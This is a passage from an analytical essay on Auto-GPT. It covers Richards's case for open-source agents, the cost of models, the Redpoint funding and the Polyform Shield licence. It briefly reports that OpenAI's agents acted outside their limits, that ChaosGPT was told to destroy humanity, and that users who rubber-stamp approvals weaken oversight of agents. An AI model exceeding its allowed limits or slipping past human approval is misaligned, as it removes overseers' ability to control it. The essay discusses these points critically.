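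The third row is the loosest match, since Auto-GPT asked for approval far more often than a consultant would expect. The fifth row is a close match, since Ctrl+C served as the off-switch. The essay suggests that the highest level may be justifiable in a closed environment, where the agent cannot affect the outside world. The README similarly advised using a virtual machine, though a virtual machine with internet access is not closed.

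The essay also notes that users who have to approve many actions may stop reading them, which it calls "meaningless rubber stamping". Asking only about important actions reduces that risk, but then the agent has to recognise which actions are important. This is the best argument for the company's move away from step approval, and a reason to let the user, not the model, decide where the checks go.

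Richards agrees with Mitchell and colleagues that people should supervise agents, but they disagree about who decides when supervision can stop. Mitchell and colleagues want developers not to build fully autonomous agents. Richards released a program that let the user switch off approval, and nothing he has said on record suggests that any level of autonomy should be off limits.

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which its agents had acted outside their limits. Searches found no comment from Richards on those incidents or on the wider risk of people losing control of AI. Neither subject comes up in the three posts on his author page or in the titles of posts on the company's blog.

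## Why did Richards argue for open-source agents, and how open is AutoGPT now?

In April 2023 Richards posted that Auto-GPT could "save humanity from mass job loss" caused by closed-source AI. ETCentric quoted the post that month, along with his reasoning that if everyone had their own team of agents, everyone would be "enabled and complete".

He gave OpenUK a fuller version of the argument in early 2024. It goes roughly like this:

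1. Agents could improve the world or make it "far worse", depending on who has them.
2. If a corporate giant developed agents privately, it would keep them to itself and use them to replace expensive staff.
3. A company that makes billions and pays out billions in wages would then keep the lot.
4. Releasing the code gives everyone equal access, so an individual can use the technology as well as a giant can.
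5. People can then pursue dreams that used to require a lot of money.

### Would free agents save jobs?

Auto-GPT was evidence against the second step, because it ran on a model that a large AI company was selling to the public. OpenAI and its rivals have mostly sold access to their models rather than reserving them for their own use.

The argument that equal access would save jobs is weaker still. Suppose a copywriter loses her job because her employer now uses an agent. The same agent lets her write faster, but her old employer still doesn't need her, and her potential clients can run the agent too. She gains if she uses it to start a business she could not have afforded to staff. Otherwise, the benefit goes mainly to whoever used to pay for copywriting.

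So open access does more to spread the profits of automation than to prevent job losses. It might increase job losses, since small employers could automate too. Richards partly acknowledged these limits when he told OpenUK that open source levels the playing field "somewhat", but in his next sentence he said it gives the individual "just as much ability" as a giant.

His company now sells agents under job titles. The "experts" on AutoGPT's website in November 2026 include Kai, an "AI executive assistant", and Max, an "AI SDR" (sales development representative, who looks for potential customers). Kai would fit his 2023 argument if it helped a sole trader who could never have paid for a human assistant, but not if it replaced one.

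### Free code, paid model

Anyone could download Auto-GPT for free, but users still needed a paid OpenAI account. The developers warned in the README copy from Significant Gravitas that "OTHERWISE NOTHING WILL WORK". People without access to GPT-4 had to use GPT-3.5. Two users with identical code could therefore have quite different agents, and OpenAI could have raised the price or cut off either user.

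How much people could do with the program also depended on their money. At about $12 for a 50-step task, someone with $120 could run ten tasks, while a company with $1.2 million could run 100,000 and hire engineers to deal with the failures. Free code helped people who could not have written the program, but it never gave them "just as much ability" as a well-funded company.

AutoGPT itself faced unequal access to AI. In the OpenUK case study from the end of 2024, published under his byline, Richards complains that UK regulation kept the company from using some cutting-edge AI technologies available in the US. He does not name the technologies.

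### Models that users can download

Users no longer have to depend on OpenAI. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. AutoGPT's website lists an integration with Ollama, software that runs such models on the user's own machine.

Downloadable models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each downloadable model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score on an index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

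Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the true gap is larger, and is the kind Richards worried about.

Running a model is also harder than downloading its weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.5 terabytes, about 47 times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. Smaller models fit on a laptop but are less capable.

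Most people would therefore rent Kimi over the internet. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives Moonshot's price as $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received. At those rates, the 50-step task that cost $12 in 2023 comes to:

- Text sent: 350,000 tokens, costing $0.70
- Text received: 25,000 tokens, costing $0.25
- Total: $0.95

A real bill would probably be higher, because newer models often write out long reasoning that the user pays for. Still, price is a much smaller obstacle than it was. Openness cannot fully explain the lower price, since Willison notes that OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same. The more distinctive benefit of published weights is that users can switch to another supplier or their own hardware if their current supplier cuts them off.

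### The safety objection

In 2023, some people concerned about AI risk thought it was a mistake to release Auto-GPT openly, because anyone could then give an agent any goal. They thought alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, was not ready. ChaosGPT, whose user told it to destroy humanity, appeared within a week of the release.

Zvi Mowshowitz was unimpressed by Auto-GPT's results but glad that people were building agents. He expected them to do it eventually, whatever anyone advised, and wanted the failures to come early, while models were too weak to do much damage. If people waited until models were far more capable, the first serious accident might be a catastrophe, a danger he called an "agent overhang".

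One critic called the reasoning circular, because the main evidence that people would not hold back from building agents was Auto-GPT itself. That is a fair criticism of the argument, but Richards could not have stopped others from building them by keeping his code private, since BabyAGI was already in development.

A harder problem for Mowshowitz is that early failures are useful only if the damage stays contained. In 2023 OpenAI could help contain it by closing an account, which would leave the agent without a model. No company can do this to an agent running on downloaded weights. Dependence on OpenAI undermined Richards's case for equality, but it also made his open release safer. Downloadable models reduce that dependence, which strengthens his case for equality but makes open release less safe.

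Richards told OpenUK that agents could make the world far worse in the wrong hands, but the only dangerous users he described were corporate giants. Equal access would also give agents to people like ChaosGPT's user. In the interview, he did not argue that the benefits of wide access outweigh this risk or that defenders need agents too.

### Building in public

Richards also had a more practical reason for openness. In the 2024 case study, he says building in public brings "constant instant feedback" because outsiders see the work "far before it's finished".

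This argument has some merit, since a user who can read the code can find the cause of a fault and send a correction. But early on, people proposed more changes than the team could assess. Companies with closed products also give unfinished versions to testers, so Richards goes too far when he claims that no other way of working can hope to get feedback so early.

He was similarly generous in estimating how much others had built. OpenUK mentioned the project's 49,000 forks, or copies on GitHub, and he described them as "nearly fifty thousand projects" trying to build something with the technology. But many people fork a project only to suggest a small change or to keep a copy.

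In 2024 AutoGPT began publishing code that people can read but may not use to compete with the company. People can still give early feedback, because that only requires being able to read the code.

### The Redpoint investment

In 2023 the README included a request for donations from anyone who could "spare a coffee". That October, the company announced a $12 million investment from the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures. Redpoint's *AutoGPT* lists the investment as seed, or early-stage, funding.

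In the transcript of Richards and Naihin's summit session, a colleague called Craig says the team chose Redpoint "because they are so dedicated to staying open source". But when OpenUK asked Richards about the decision, he said many factors went into it, including Redpoint's commitment to open source and history with it. The company remained registered in the UK.

According to AI Engineer's *AutoGPT* (2026), the new company hired most of the project's maintainers. It now had to pay their salaries and needed something to sell. An investor like Redpoint makes money only if the company becomes much more valuable, which is difficult if any rival can take the product and sell it. Less than a year later the company changed the licence, though there is no evidence that Redpoint asked it to.

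### Two licences

When Richards launched the AutoGPT Platform in September 2024, he announced that most of the project's code would stay under the MIT License, but the Platform's folder would use the Polyform Shield license. The MIT License lets people do almost anything with the code, including selling it, as long as they keep the copyright notice. Polyform Shield, as reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, allows use for any purpose except providing a product that competes with the software or with any product its owner provides using it.

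| | MIT License | Polyform Shield License |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Most of the repository, including the original agent | The Platform |
| Reading and changing the code | Allowed | Allowed |
| Selling a product that uses the code | Allowed | Allowed if the product does not compete |
| Selling a rival version | Allowed | Forbidden |

Richards said, for example, that a business could run an online tool that writes search-optimised articles with an AutoGPT agent working in the background, which "would probably not compete". It could not, he said, offer outsiders direct access to the Platform as a service.

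The range of forbidden uses can grow. A co-founder of the PolyForm Project, which drafts these standard licences, explains in *Polyform Noncompete Licenses* (2020) that one of its licences forbids competing with a project, while the broader Polyform Shield forbids competing with the company behind it. In 2026 AutoGPT's experts include Maria, an "AI SEO writer" that drafts search-optimised articles, so the tool Richards offered as a safe example might now count as a competitor. The licence lets someone already selling such a tool keep using older versions of the code, but not new ones.

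Richards defended the change by saying it let the company share more of its technology than "a viable business model would usually permit". AutoGPT published its server and marketplace code, which companies often keep secret, but the Platform is still more restricted than the 2023 program.

The OpenUK case study describes Polyform Shield as a "proprietary licence" that is largely open but "does not qualify as open source". It presents the arrangement as "open core", in which a company gives away a basic product and earns money from a fuller one. But AutoGPT's open core is the older agent, while the company's new work and revenue are in the Platform.

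The restriction fits one part of Richards's argument quite well, because individuals can still use the Platform for their own work but a corporate giant cannot sell it as a service and take AutoGPT's customers. It equally prevents a small start-up from offering a cheaper version. Richards had also praised open source to OpenUK as a foundation that doesn't rely on one company surviving. But as long as AutoGPT is selling the Platform, nobody else may offer a competing version.

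The MIT License allows outside developers to maintain their own copies of AutoGPT's older code. One of them, Textualization, maintains a copy on GitHub called *AutoGPT Classic* and describes the new AutoGPT as being under "a proprietary license". The copy comes with a warning that it receives no security updates, which shows a weakness of relying on volunteers.

Both licences were still in force in late November 2026, according to AutoGPT's documentation. The company nevertheless calls the Platform's code "open-source" on its website. That fits the loose description Richards gave OpenUK in 2024, of technology built in public with code that anyone can inspect and use for free, but not the usual definition, which requires permission to use the code for any purpose. On the same website, the company describes a competitor, n8n, as "fair-code", a term for software with public code and commercial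 restrictions, and the Platform belongs in much the same category.

In one respect, users are more independent than they were in 2023. They can run the whole Platform on their own hardware without paying AutoGPT, and ten of its AI blocks can use a downloaded model through Ollama. The 2023 licence was more permissive, but users had to pay OpenAI to use the program at all.
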